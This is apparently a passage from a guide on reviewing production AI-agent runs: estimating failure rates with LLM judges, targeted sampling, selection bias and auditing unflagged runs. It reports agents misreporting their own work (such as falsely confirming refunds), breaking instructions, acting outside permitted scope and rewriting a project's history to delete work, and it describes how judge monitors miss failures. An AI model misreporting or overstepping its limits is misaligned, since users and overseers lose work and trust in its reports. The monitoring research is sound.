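Even a perfectly random sample of last week's runs may not predict next week's failure rate. Suppose one reseller's faulty script caused 1,000 of last week's 2,500 failures. The 5% is a fair estimate for last week, but if the reseller fixes the script, next week's rate will be close to 3%. An hour-long outage of the payment service has a similar effect across many customers. To show how much the rate might vary with a different set of customers, the shop can calculate its interval by resampling whole customers instead of single runs. It should also check whether a handful of accounts or a single hour produced most of the failures, because failures that share a cause are much weaker evidence about the agent in general than the same number with different causes.

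### Adding a judge to the human labels

A judge model can label all 50,000 runs for a small fraction of what human review would cost, but its labels contain errors. Suppose it flags 8% of the week's runs as failures. It also labels the 200 random runs that people have read, with these results:

| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find a failure | 9 | 1 | 10 |
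| Reviewers find no failure | 9 | 181 | 190 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

On the labelled sample, the judge's rate is 9% and the human rate 5%, so the judge overstates failures by four points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts that error from the judge's rate on all runs:

8% + (5% − 9%) = 4%

The method is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, provided that the human labels are correct and the 200 runs are a random sample of those the judge labelled. But it is not always more precise than using the human labels alone. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give its variance as the sum of two parts. One comes from the judge's labels on the large pool and is tiny with 50,000 runs, and the other comes from the differences between human and judge labels on the small sample. In the table, the human and judge labels disagree on 10 runs, which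 is also the number of failures. The standard error is therefore about 1.6 points, slightly worse than the 1.5 the shop would have had without a judge.

The remedy is to trust the judge only in part. The judge flagged 9% of the labelled sample but 8% of all runs, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more failures than the week as a whole. A tuned estimate starts from the human rate and makes a partial adjustment for this:

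5% + w × (8% − 9%)

The best weight w depends on how strongly the human and judge labels are correlated. For the shop it is about one half, which gives an estimate of 4.5% with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The shop would need roughly 350 human labels to get the same precision without the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that, with the best weight, this estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone. But the shop has to estimate the weight too, which adds some noise when there are few human labels.

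### Correcting for the judge's error rates

An older approach describes the judge by two numbers. Its true-positive rate is the share of real failures that it flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Its false-positive rate is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 190, or 4.7%. The rate at which the judge flags runs is then

judge's rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true failure rate.

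Solving for the true failure rate gives (8% − 4.7%) / (90% − 4.7%), or 3.8%.

This correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, because nearly all runs are good. If the judge flagged 6% of good runs instead of 4.7%, the estimate would drop from 3.8% to 2.4%. Changing the true-positive rate from 90% to 80% would only raise it to 4.3%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for small errors at a failure rate of 5%, an error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the true-positive rate. The shop should therefore worry more about false alarms than missed failures when it uses a judge to measure a rate, though the priority may well be the reverse when it uses one to find failures.

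*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, and a large set of judge labels to estimate how often the judge reports a failure. It sets a stricter threshold when the error rates are uncertain. On simulated data and three public datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses, it kept false approvals near the intended 5%. But the judge had to be accurate enough for the test to approve good models more often than one using only the human labels, and prediction-powered methods usually did better still.

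Feng and colleagues also derived a condition for when the judge is worth using in their test. If the limit is 5%, the true failure rate is close to that, and the judge catches 90% of failures, the judge helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 3.4% of good runs. The shop's judge wrongly flags 4.7%, so it doesn't meet the condition. If the limit and the true rate were both 1%, the cutoff would drop to about 0.7%. They add that their approximations become less reliable when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is extremely small.

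Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, keeping the error rates within plausible bounds taken from the human labels. If the judge caught nine of 10 failures, for example, the bounds on its true-positive rate would be about 71% and 94%. This method reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, including prediction-powered ones. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The tradeoff is a small bias, which more data will not remove if the bounds are wrong.

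Both kinds of correction depend on the labelled runs resembling the rest. The judge's error rates can change whenever the agent does, so measuring them once and reusing them for months is risky. If an update makes the agent's closing messages more confident, the judge may start to miss failures it used to catch, and only fresh human labels would reveal this. The shop also shouldn't correct the judge with the same runs it used to write the judge's instructions, because the judge will look more accurate on those than on new ones. Both methods also treat the human label as the truth, although reviewers sometimes disagree.

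High agreement with human reviewers does not replace these checks. If 5% of runs fail, a judge that passes every run will agree with the reviewers 95% of the time but estimate a failure rate of zero. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 95% agreement can be off by five points in either direction. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to failures and successes, is more informative. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 combinations of judging method and model on runs by phone-operating agents, and found that judges with higher balanced accuracy made smaller errors in estimating success rates. The best judge reached 90.9%, and its success rates for 24 agents had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones. A correlation that high is useful for ranking agents, but it does not rule out a constant error, since overestimating every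 success rate by five points would leave it unchanged.

### How many human reviews a judge saves

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, examines how many human reviews a study still needs when a judge rates all N items and people rate a random subset, with each item's chance of human review known in advance. That number depends mainly on R², the squared correlation between the human ratings and those predicted from the judge's labels. R² is 0 if the judge's labels don't help predict the human ratings and 1 if they predict them perfectly.

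In one of Kim's examples, a team wants the precision of 200 human ratings and has a judge with an R² of 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, the team needs 65 human ratings. If it rates 400, the team needs just under 100. Each additional judge label helps less, and the number of human ratings needed cannot fall below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. These figures come from a formula, not from a trial with reviewers.

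An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach when failures are rare. For the shop's 50,000 runs, the table below uses Kim's formula to show how many human reviews, combined with a judge, would give as precise an estimate as 200 reviews without one.

| True failure rate | Failures caught | Good runs wrongly flagged | R² | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 54 |
| 5% | 90% | 4.7% | 0.42 | 116 |
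| 5% | 65% | 35% | 0.02 | 196 |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 0.42 | 116 |
| 1% | 90% | 4.7% | 0.14 | 173 |

The shop's judge would save 84 of the 200 reviews at a failure rate of 5%, but only 27 at 1%. The judge in the third row is about as weak as the judges Advani tested on false claims of success, and it would save four reviews. For that failure, the nightly check of promised refunds against the refunds table could replace the judge in the same formulas.

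Kim also looked at assigning more human reviews to the kinds of item that the judge predicts badly. This saved up to 12.9% of the reviews when R² was 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. A bigger concern is that R² has to be estimated from a pilot study. If the estimate is too high, the team will plan too few human reviews, so Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low value. The shop's R² of 0.42 is based on only 10 failures, so it would be unwise to cut the weekly reviews to 116 straight away.

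For the most advanced agents, there is also a limit to how many human labels a judge model can save. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when strong models judged much weaker ones. A company that uses the same model as both agent and judge should expect this limit to apply, unless the judge has access to information that the agent didn't, such as the refunds table.

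Using fewer human labels can require many more runs. Without a judge, Li and colleagues' search for new kinds of failure needed 3,045 checked labels and 3,045 runs. When they added an imperfect judge, one version of the method needed only 896 checked labels but 8,943 runs. Another version, which requested a checked label whenever the judge was unsure, needed 3,297 checked labels, more than with no judge. These simulations appear to have used labels from a newer language model in place of human ones. The extra runs would not be a problem for the shop, which has 50,000 a week, but they could be for a team that has to pay for every test run before a launch.

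Combining methods saves less than the sum of their separate savings. Liu and colleagues found that after they sorted items into ten strata by judge score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the strata already contained most of the information in the judge's scores. The shop could therefore get much of the benefit of a judge without correction formulas by sorting the week's runs into a few bands by judge score, reading a proportional number from each, and weighting the human labels.

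## Finding failures and risky runs

When the shop wants to collect failures and not to estimate a rate, it can draw a targeted sample. It computes something cheap for all 50,000 runs and uses the result to pick the few that people read. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, compare five ways of choosing, ordered from the most exploratory to the most targeted:

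| Method | What reviewers read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any run, with equal probability | A small batch can miss rare cases |
| Clustering | Examples from each group of similar runs | The groups depend on the features and settings |
| Data analysis | Runs with extreme values, such as very slow ones | An extreme value may have nothing to do with quality |
| Classification | Runs that a model flags as likely failures | It favors problems the model already knows how to find |
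| Feedback | Runs with negative user feedback | It misses problems that users don't report |

Husain and Shankar advise new teams to explore first and to rely more on signals as they learn what their failures look like. They give no formula for the mix, which depends on a team's goals.

### Extreme values and rules

The simplest way to target a sample is to sort the runs by length, duration, cost or number of tool calls and take the top of the list. Long runs often go wrong, as most of the long conversations in Chen and colleagues' comparison did. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites similar findings that coding agents' longer and more variable runs often fail.

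Length is still an unreliable guide. When Broadwater and Broadwater looked for prompts with hidden failures, starting with the longest prompts found 1.64 times as many failures as chance for one model but only 0.82 times as many for another. They studied single prompts, not agent runs, but sorting agent runs by length can also miss failures. The kettle run, with three tool calls and a polite ending, would never reach the top of a list sorted that way.

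An extreme value can also point to something other than a bad decision. In *Taxi*, a report on a system for analyzing large collections of runs, Dar (2026) examined four agents that checked 2,737 software security warnings. The runs with the most unusual sequences of steps mostly ended in correct decisions. Runs that hit the 20-step limit contained two to three times the usual share of searches for code definitions, which suggested a fault in the search tool rather than the models.

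A rule is a condition that code can check, such as an error in a tool result, the same call three times in a row, or a refund with no identity check before it. Rules take little compute and give consistent results. The best ones compare the record with the outcome, as the nightly check of promised refunds does.

Rules based only on tool results miss many failures. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read groups of similar tool outputs and write rules for spotting suspicious ones. Among 73 failed runs, the rules flagged 25 of the 44 by general-purpose agents (57%) but only nine of the 29 in a simulated shop (31%). In customer service, an agent can fail without producing an error if it uses a working tool to do something the customer didn't want.

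Adding a judge model raised detection to between 72% and 100%, depending on the model and the dataset. Every run in the test had failed, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and these figures don't measure false alarms.

The shop should test each rule on known failures before relying on it. In Taxi, an engineer can list past bad runs alongside a check, and the system reports an error if the check fails to flag them. It also reports "skip" instead of "pass" when a check finds no relevant runs to examine. Otherwise, a misspelled tool name in a check could make it look as if the week had no failures.

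### Complaints and corrections

Customers often notice failures that leave no error in the record, but they rarely press a button to report them. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant and found 65 clicks on "dislike", 199 written complaints, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones. At the same rates, the shop would get about 80 dislikes a week, and reviewers could read all of them. It would also get about 13,000 repeated requests, which reviewers would have to sample. A repeated request is a weaker sign of dissatisfaction than a dislike, since some people repeat a request only to see another answer.

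The wording of a user's follow-up message is another signal. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated only 0.6% of turns, but a language model detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8%, nearly all of it negative. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of the negative labels in a sample. The model at first mistook pasted error messages for frustration, so the researchers had to separate pasted text from what developers wrote.

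Teams that use several signals need a way to combine them. *TRACE* (2026) gives explicit signals, such as a thumbs-down or a failed tool call, a weight of 1.0, and gives implicit ones 0.8 or 0.5. It multiplies each weight by the detector's confidence, takes the highest result, and escalates a session that reaches 0.7 or contains any explicit signal. A signal with a weight of 0.5 can therefore never trigger a review, and several together can't either, because the formula doesn't add the scores. A team that wants to catch slowly building frustration would need a different formula.

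Complaints don't always mean the agent made a mistake. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or happy with a subtly wrong one, like the kettle customer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort feedback from real conversations. It classified only 48% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question, and the rest as personal, such as a user wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

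Even so, complaints contain information that a judge model may lack. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had a model revise each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback and once without. In cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a judge model preferred that revision 81% of the time when a small model had written the revisions, but only 55% of the time when a stronger model had. So if a customer complains about a run and the judge finds nothing wrong, a person should still read the run.

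### What pushback revealed in 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used developers' corrections to find failures in 20,574 coding-agent sessions. The sessions came from 1,639 software projects and were recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half of these episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

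| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 3% |

Some episodes appear in more than one row. Malformed commands are the easiest of these problems for an error rule to catch, but they are also the rarest. Misreported work, the category closest to the kettle run, is about eight times as common. Problems per developer message fell over the period, but broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of them.

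In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. A random sample of 200 episodes would have about a 13% chance of including any of them. The count is approximate because the model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample.

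Problems also tended to recur within a project. After a session with a problem, the next session had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. When reviewers find a failure, the shop could have them read that customer's next conversation.

Searching for pushback misses problems that developers fixed by hand without comment. Tang and colleagues expect it to miss minor coding errors more often than violated instructions, so the shares in the table partly reflect which problems developers complain about. The sessions also came only from developers who made their logs public.

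### Testing signals against a length rule

Chen and colleagues combined rules and corrections in one score and tested whether it found more useful runs than simpler methods. Their detectors don't need a language model. Some match phrases in the user's messages, such as corrections, requests for a human and thanks. Others detect failed or repeated tool calls. The researchers included thanks because they wanted good examples as well as failures. The kettle run would trigger two detectors, one for the failed tool call and one for the thank-you, and a rule for that combination could help the shop.

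This is the blind comparison of 300 τ-bench runs described earlier, with 100 runs for each method. A run counted as informative if at least two of the three experts found enough evidence in it to support a plausible idea for improving the agent.

| | Signals | Ten or more user messages | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative runs | 82% | 74% | 54% |
| 95% confidence interval | 73–89% | 64–82% | 44–64% |
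| Informative among failed runs | 96.2% | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Informative among successful runs | 66.7% | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| Informative, adjusted for the share of failed runs | 77.6% | 62.7% | 54.0% |

The gap between signals and the length rule was not statistically significant (p = 0.232). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 23% of the time.

The length rule selected mostly failed runs, which gave it one advantage that the last row removes. That row applies each method's rates for failed and successful runs to the random sample's mix of 37% failed and 63% successful. For signals, this gives 0.37 × 96.2% + 0.63 × 66.7%, or 77.6%. The gap between signals and length then grows from eight points to 15. By a rough calculation, 15 points is about two standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive but not firm, especially as the length sample contained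 only 30 successful runs.

The benefit also depended on the type of task. In the airline tasks, 86% to 96% of the runs each method selected were informative, so there was little to gain. In the retail tasks, which are closer to the shop's work, 78% of the runs selected by signals were informative, compared with 66% of those selected by length and 35% of those selected at random.

The three experts agreed only moderately on which runs were informative. Their Gwet's AC1 score was 0.477, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and individual experts marked between 57% and 74% of the runs as informative. Since all three labelled every run, a strict or lenient expert affected all the methods, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages. For the 130 runs that all three marked as informative, agreement on the main reason was much higher, at 0.829.

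A language model played the customers in the study, and the shop's real customers may complain, give up or say thank you in ways that the phrase lists don't cover. The measure also ignores how serious a problem is and how many kinds of problem a sample contains, so 82 examples of one harmless fault would score as well as 82 different dangerous ones. The researchers sorted the informative runs by main reason and found similar proportions under each method, but nearly all of the runs fell into just two broad categories, tool use and conversation. They also note that signals won't find a run that is wrong but reads fluently and looks ordinary.

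### Clusters and near-duplicates

Clustering can find problems that nobody has thought to write a rule for. The usual method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then groups similar embeddings. Reviewers read a few examples from each group. Suppose the shop sorts its runs into 40 groups, one of which has only 50 runs. Reading one run per group guarantees that reviewers see a run from that small group, while 40 runs chosen at random would have only a 4% chance of including one.

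Dar describes five faults that users of Taxi found by clustering the individual steps of production runs. One cluster consisted of steps in which a search returned nothing, because the tool was wrongly reporting "no match" for valid searches. The agents tried other approaches and often finished the task anyway, so success rates did not reveal the fault. Another cluster consisted of nearly identical login failures, all caused by one revoked credential. The other three faults were agents working outside their permitted scope, agents looking up the same unchanging fact thousands of times, and agents trying to use a tool that nobody had installed. These anecdotes show that clustering can find such faults, but not how often it does.

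What a cluster can reveal depends on the features used to form it. Dar grouped the steps of the four security agents in two ways, by what the agent was doing and by what the code was about. Grouping by what the code was about showed that all four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on certain warnings about web pages and network settings. At the shop, grouping by product would scatter the expired-card failures among kettles, shoes and lamps, while grouping by tool result would put them together. A failure that happens only once won't form a cluster either way.

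Near-duplicate removal saves reviewers from reading the same kind of run 50 times. Phan and colleagues apply it to tool outputs before writing their rules. They replace details such as dates and identifiers with standard markers, then compare the sets of words using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = words that appear in both texts / words that appear in either text.

If two outputs each contain 20 distinct words and share 17 of them, their similarity is 17/23, or 0.74. With a threshold of 0.7, the system treats them as duplicates, keeps one, and adds to its count, which shows how common the pattern is.

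Microsoft's Foundry tool thins out near-identical requests with MinHash, which estimates how similar texts are by comparing short fingerprints of them. Users can request 15 to 1,000 rows but may get fewer if the period has too few distinct traces. Users don't configure the individual filters, so the shop would not have the selection probabilities it needs to estimate a failure rate.

Removing duplicates can discard failures, and so can the tool's filter for low-content messages. A customer who sends only "?" may be waiting for an agent that has stopped replying. The kettle run differs by only a few words from a refund that worked, so a filter could discard it as a duplicate. The shop can avoid this by first grouping runs by tool results and outcome, then removing duplicates only within each group.

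### Judges, classifiers and active learning

A judge model can read every run and pass the most suspicious ones to people. The main objection is often cost. Dar raises it, as do Chen and colleagues. It is a serious concern with many millions of runs, but less so for the shop. Phan and colleagues' judge needs one model call per run and cost $0.42 for 73 runs with GPT-5-mini. At that price, judging all 50,000 of the shop's weekly runs would cost about $285.

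A bigger concern is that a judge can miss many problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge with a full human review of conversations with a commercial food-ordering agent. The judge found well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people had confirmed. It caught those visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, but missed those that required following the conversation, such as the wrong items in the cart. Its instructions covered intent, brand voice and personalization, which may explain part of the result.

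In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk to test how much a judge's results depend on what it sees and is told to do. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the faultless versions just as often, because its input was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of those kinds and flagged none of 100 clean runs, but it mostly overlooked invented promises in the reply. For the kettle run, the shop would need to ask the judge about the steps and the reply separately.

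Judges can flag good runs as well as miss bad ones. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), GPT-6 judges asked to locate the mistake in a run reported one in nearly all of 47 failed runs, but also in eight of 10 successful ones. One human annotator flagged none of those 10, and another flagged one. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict user satisfaction and found them too generous. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89% of the good interactions but only 62% of the bad ones. Before the shop uses a judge to choose runs, it should test the judge on both known failures and runs that reviewers have found to be good.

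A small classifier trained on labelled runs may find more failures than a general-purpose judge. Advani compared the two on false claims of success in simulated customer service. The 5% of runs that the classifier ranked most suspicious contained 51% of the false successes, while the judge's top 5% contained 6%, barely more than random selection would find. When the classifier flagged 10% of runs, half of the flags were false alarms, which is too many for automatic action but acceptable for choosing what people read. However, the classifier needs labelled failures to learn from, and it may not recognize new kinds.

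Active learning uses each new label to decide what people should read next. In a walkthrough by Shankar, the coding agent Claude Code clusters the traces and offers examples from each cluster. Whenever the reviewer saves a label, Claude Code updates its list of failure types and looks for similar or different cases.

Broadwater and Broadwater tested one round of a similar approach on prompts. They tried each prompt five times, trained a model on the results, and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25% of the hidden failures for one language model and 19% for another. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well, with 24% and 17%. The shop could therefore start by looking up the runs most similar to the kettle run, without training anything. If it did only that, it would increasingly pick runs with faults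 it had already found, so it should also pick some runs unlike any that reviewers have read.

### Ranking by possible harm

All these methods look for runs that probably failed, but a run that probably went well can still deserve review if a failure would do serious harm. Reviewers can account for both likelihood and harm by multiplying them, which is the usual approach. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an agent reported a $48 card refund it never made, and a 5% chance that it sent a $900 bank transfer to the wrong person. The expected loss is about $19 for the refund and $45 for the transfer, so the transfer should be reviewed first, although it is far less likely to be wrong. A mistaken transfer is also harder to fix, because the shop may never recover the $900 but can still send the missing $48.

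Such estimates are often little better than guesses, especially for rare events. For the most harmful actions, it is simpler to ignore the chance of failure and review every one. If the shop's agent makes 30 irreversible bank transfers a week, reviewers can read all 30, including those that triggered no signal. If it made 300, they could sample them, giving larger transfers a greater chance of selection. Reviewing a transfer afterwards doesn't recover the money, so approval before payment is still needed.

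Agents can also cause harm that isn't financial. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible. The researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, but they suspect that many of the riskiest calls were tests.

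Averages work for an overview like this, but not for choosing which runs to review. A conversation with nine harmless lookups and one disclosure of a stranger's address has a low average risk score, so the shop should rank each run by its most dangerous action.

### Dividing the 200 weekly reviews

The shop can now divide its 200 reviews among four kinds of pick. The numbers below are one reasonable choice, not a standard:

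| How the shop picks runs | First month | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 50,000 | 100 | 60 |
| High harm: every irreversible bank transfer | 30 | 30 |
| Signals: tool errors, corrections, repeated calls | 30 | 90 |
| Clusters: one run from each of the chosen groups | 40 | 20 |

In the first month, the shop knows little about how its agent fails, so it uses 140 of its 200 picks to explore. The 30 signal picks could be split into 10 for each signal. If 40% of runs with a refund error contain a false claim, as in the earlier example, 10 of those runs should yield about four false claims, compared with about two from the 100 random runs.

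The random picks also show when to shift reviews toward runs that trigger signals. At a failure rate of 5%, a month of 400 random runs would contain about 20 failures. If 16 of those had triggered at least one signal, the signals would be catching most failures, and the shop could make that shift. If only eight had, it should keep reviewing random runs and use the other 12 failures to design new signals.

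Husain and Shankar recommend keeping some random traces in every batch because they can reveal failures that current signals miss. Cutting the random traces from 100 to 60 raises the standard error of the weekly failure rate from 2.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Pooling four weeks lowers it to 1.4, provided the agent hasn't changed over that period. The shop can also include the targeted picks in the estimate if it draws them at random within each group and weights every run by the inverse of its total chance of selection.

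The 90 signal picks shouldn't all go to the most productive signal. Once engineers understand the expired-card fault, they learn very little from another 30 examples, so a few a week are enough to check that the fix still works. The freed reviews can go to newer signals, including any found through the random and cluster picks. The number of high-harm reviews stays at 30 unless the number of transfers changes, because a mistaken transfer would do just as much harm after six months of finding no errors.

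If the shop gives the agent a new tool or replaces the agent's model, the shop should go back to the first month's split for a few weeks, because its signals are based on how the old agent failed.

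## Selection bias: what the reviewed sample leaves out

Every way of picking runs finds some failures more easily than others. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the runs reviewers read and the runs they want to draw conclusions about. If most of the shop's 200 weekly picks come from complaints, signals and classifiers, its reviewers will see many of the failures these methods find easily and may not know that others exist.

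### Failures that customers don't report

Users can only complain about failures they notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were clearly visible failures, and the other 9% were mixed.

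The 79% is probably too high for a customer-service agent. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent a single message and so never reacted to the reply. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to newer models. The failure rate dropped from about 42% to under 10%, and most failures were still invisible. But nobody was there to react to the new replies, so we can't infer much about today's users from this result.

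Complaints also distort the picture of which failures are common. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often check the result themselves. Anthropic calls user feedback "sparse and self-selected" and notes that it skews toward severe problems. At the shop, customers will notice the wrong shoes at once, but few will question a $3 restocking fee that shouldn't apply. This distortion shows up as a gap between complaints and outcomes. Complaints are a poor guide to missing refunds, for example, if the nightly check finds 1,000 of them and only 50 customers have complained.

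### Filters that return familiar problems

A classifier trained on known failures mostly finds more failures of the same kinds. Reviewers usually check it by reading the trajectories it flags and calculating its precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision gives no information about the failures the classifier misses.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a small language model that labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, but it would have passed a precision check because it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. It caught postings that mentioned remote work at the top of a short text and missed those that mentioned it once in a long one. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, so an analysis using these labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. About two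 thirds of that error came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. Labelling more postings with the same model would not have helped, because it would have kept making the same kind of mistake.

A filter can also react to a topic instead of a fault. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated other kinds of case. Reviewers relying on that judge would read many refunds, good and bad, and hardly any escalations. Reviewers can spot such a filter when its flagged runs stop adding new kinds of failure to the shop's list while randomly picked runs still do.

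### Long runs and heavy users

Suppose that 5,000 of the week's runs are long and 20% of them fail, while about 3.3% of the other 45,000 fail. Reviewing only the long runs would turn up failures at six times the rate of the other runs, but it would miss 1,500 of the week's 2,500 failures. The missed failures include short runs like the kettle run, in which the agent made a confident error without ever getting stuck. A shop that relies on this filter will collect many loops, retries and timeouts, but few quick wrong answers.

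Which runs a length filter selects also depends on how it measures length. In *DeployBench* (2026), a test in which agents set up published research software, Grok-4.20 issued only about 10 commands per task, but those contained 115 smaller commands. A filter that counts tool calls would have treated its runs as short.

Heavy users dominate a sample because they produce more runs. In *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026), 25 accounts chosen for their number of flagged replies produced about 76% of all flagged replies. A second list of 25, chosen by the share of each account's replies that were flagged, had a flagging rate about 1.85 times the first list's in held-out test data. The first list favored busy accounts and left out some whose replies were flagged at a higher rate.

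At the shop, this would show up as the same few account names appearing week after week. If one reseller sends 10,000 of the 50,000 runs, even a random sample of 200 will include about 40 from that reseller. Such a sample is right for estimating what share of runs fail, but much less useful for estimating what share of customers have had a failure.

### How past findings steer later searches

Suppose that false refund claims and wrong delivery addresses each affect 500 runs a week. A random sample of 200 should include about two of each, but the first sample happens to contain three false claims and one wrong address. The shop promotes the false claims, engineers write a signal for them, and the signal brings in 40 more. The collection now holds 43 false claims and one wrong address, although the two failures are equally common. A classifier trained on this collection would widen the gap.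 A sign of this problem is that known failures take up a growing share of the targeted picks but not of the random ones.

The same imbalance can affect the agent. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimization. Its team tested web search in Claude both with questions that needed a search and with questions Claude should answer from memory. Testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searches for almost everything. If the shop promotes only false refund confirmations, its agent may hesitate to confirm refunds that did go through, so the shop should promote some correct confirmations too.

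### Auditing the unflagged runs

A team that reviews only flagged runs can count how many of its alerts were right, but not how many failures had no alert. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no calculation from the flagged runs alone can give the number of missed failures. For example, two weeks could have identical flagged runs, while every unflagged run is good in one week and bad in the other. Reviewers who read only the flagged runs would see the same evidence in both weeks and couldn't tell them apart.

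The main check is therefore to read a random sample of unflagged runs. Suppose the shop's filter, which combines all its signals, flags 2,500 of the week's 50,000 runs, and reviewers read 100 runs from each group:

| | Runs in the week | Runs read | Bad runs found | Estimated bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,500 | 100 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Unflagged | 47,500 | 100 | 2 | 950 |
| Total | 50,000 | 200 | 62 | 2,450 |

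The estimated failure rate is 2,450 out of 50,000, or 4.9%. The filter flags 1,500 of the 2,450 bad runs, or about 61%. The unflagged group contains the remaining bad runs, nearly 40% of the total, even though 98% of its runs are good, because it is 19 times as large as the flagged group.

The 61% is very uncertain because it depends on only two bad runs. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 100 is 0.24% to 7.0%, or about 115 to 3,340 missed runs. If the figure of 1,500 is right, the filter catches between 31% and 93% of the bad runs. Uncertainty about the flagged group matters much less. The interval for 60 in 100 is about 50% to 70%, which alone would put the share between 57% and 65%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula accounts for both uncertainties and gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 27% for the share of bad runs the filter catches.

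If 2% of unflagged runs are bad, a sample of 100 of them has a 13% chance of containing no bad runs, which would make the filter seem to catch everything. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that this gives people who evaluate their own filter a reason to read as few unflagged items as possible.

A real audit had similarly wide limits. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of failures in the software that runs AI models, used a filter to find relevant records. Two people checked 600 of the records it excluded and found four that it should have kept. Although 99.3% of the checked exclusions were correct, the four misses implied about 45 among all the excluded records, with an interval of 14 to 111. The filter had therefore kept between 70% and 95% of the relevant records. One batch of 200 contained no misses, so a team that read only that batch might have concluded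 that the filter was perfect.

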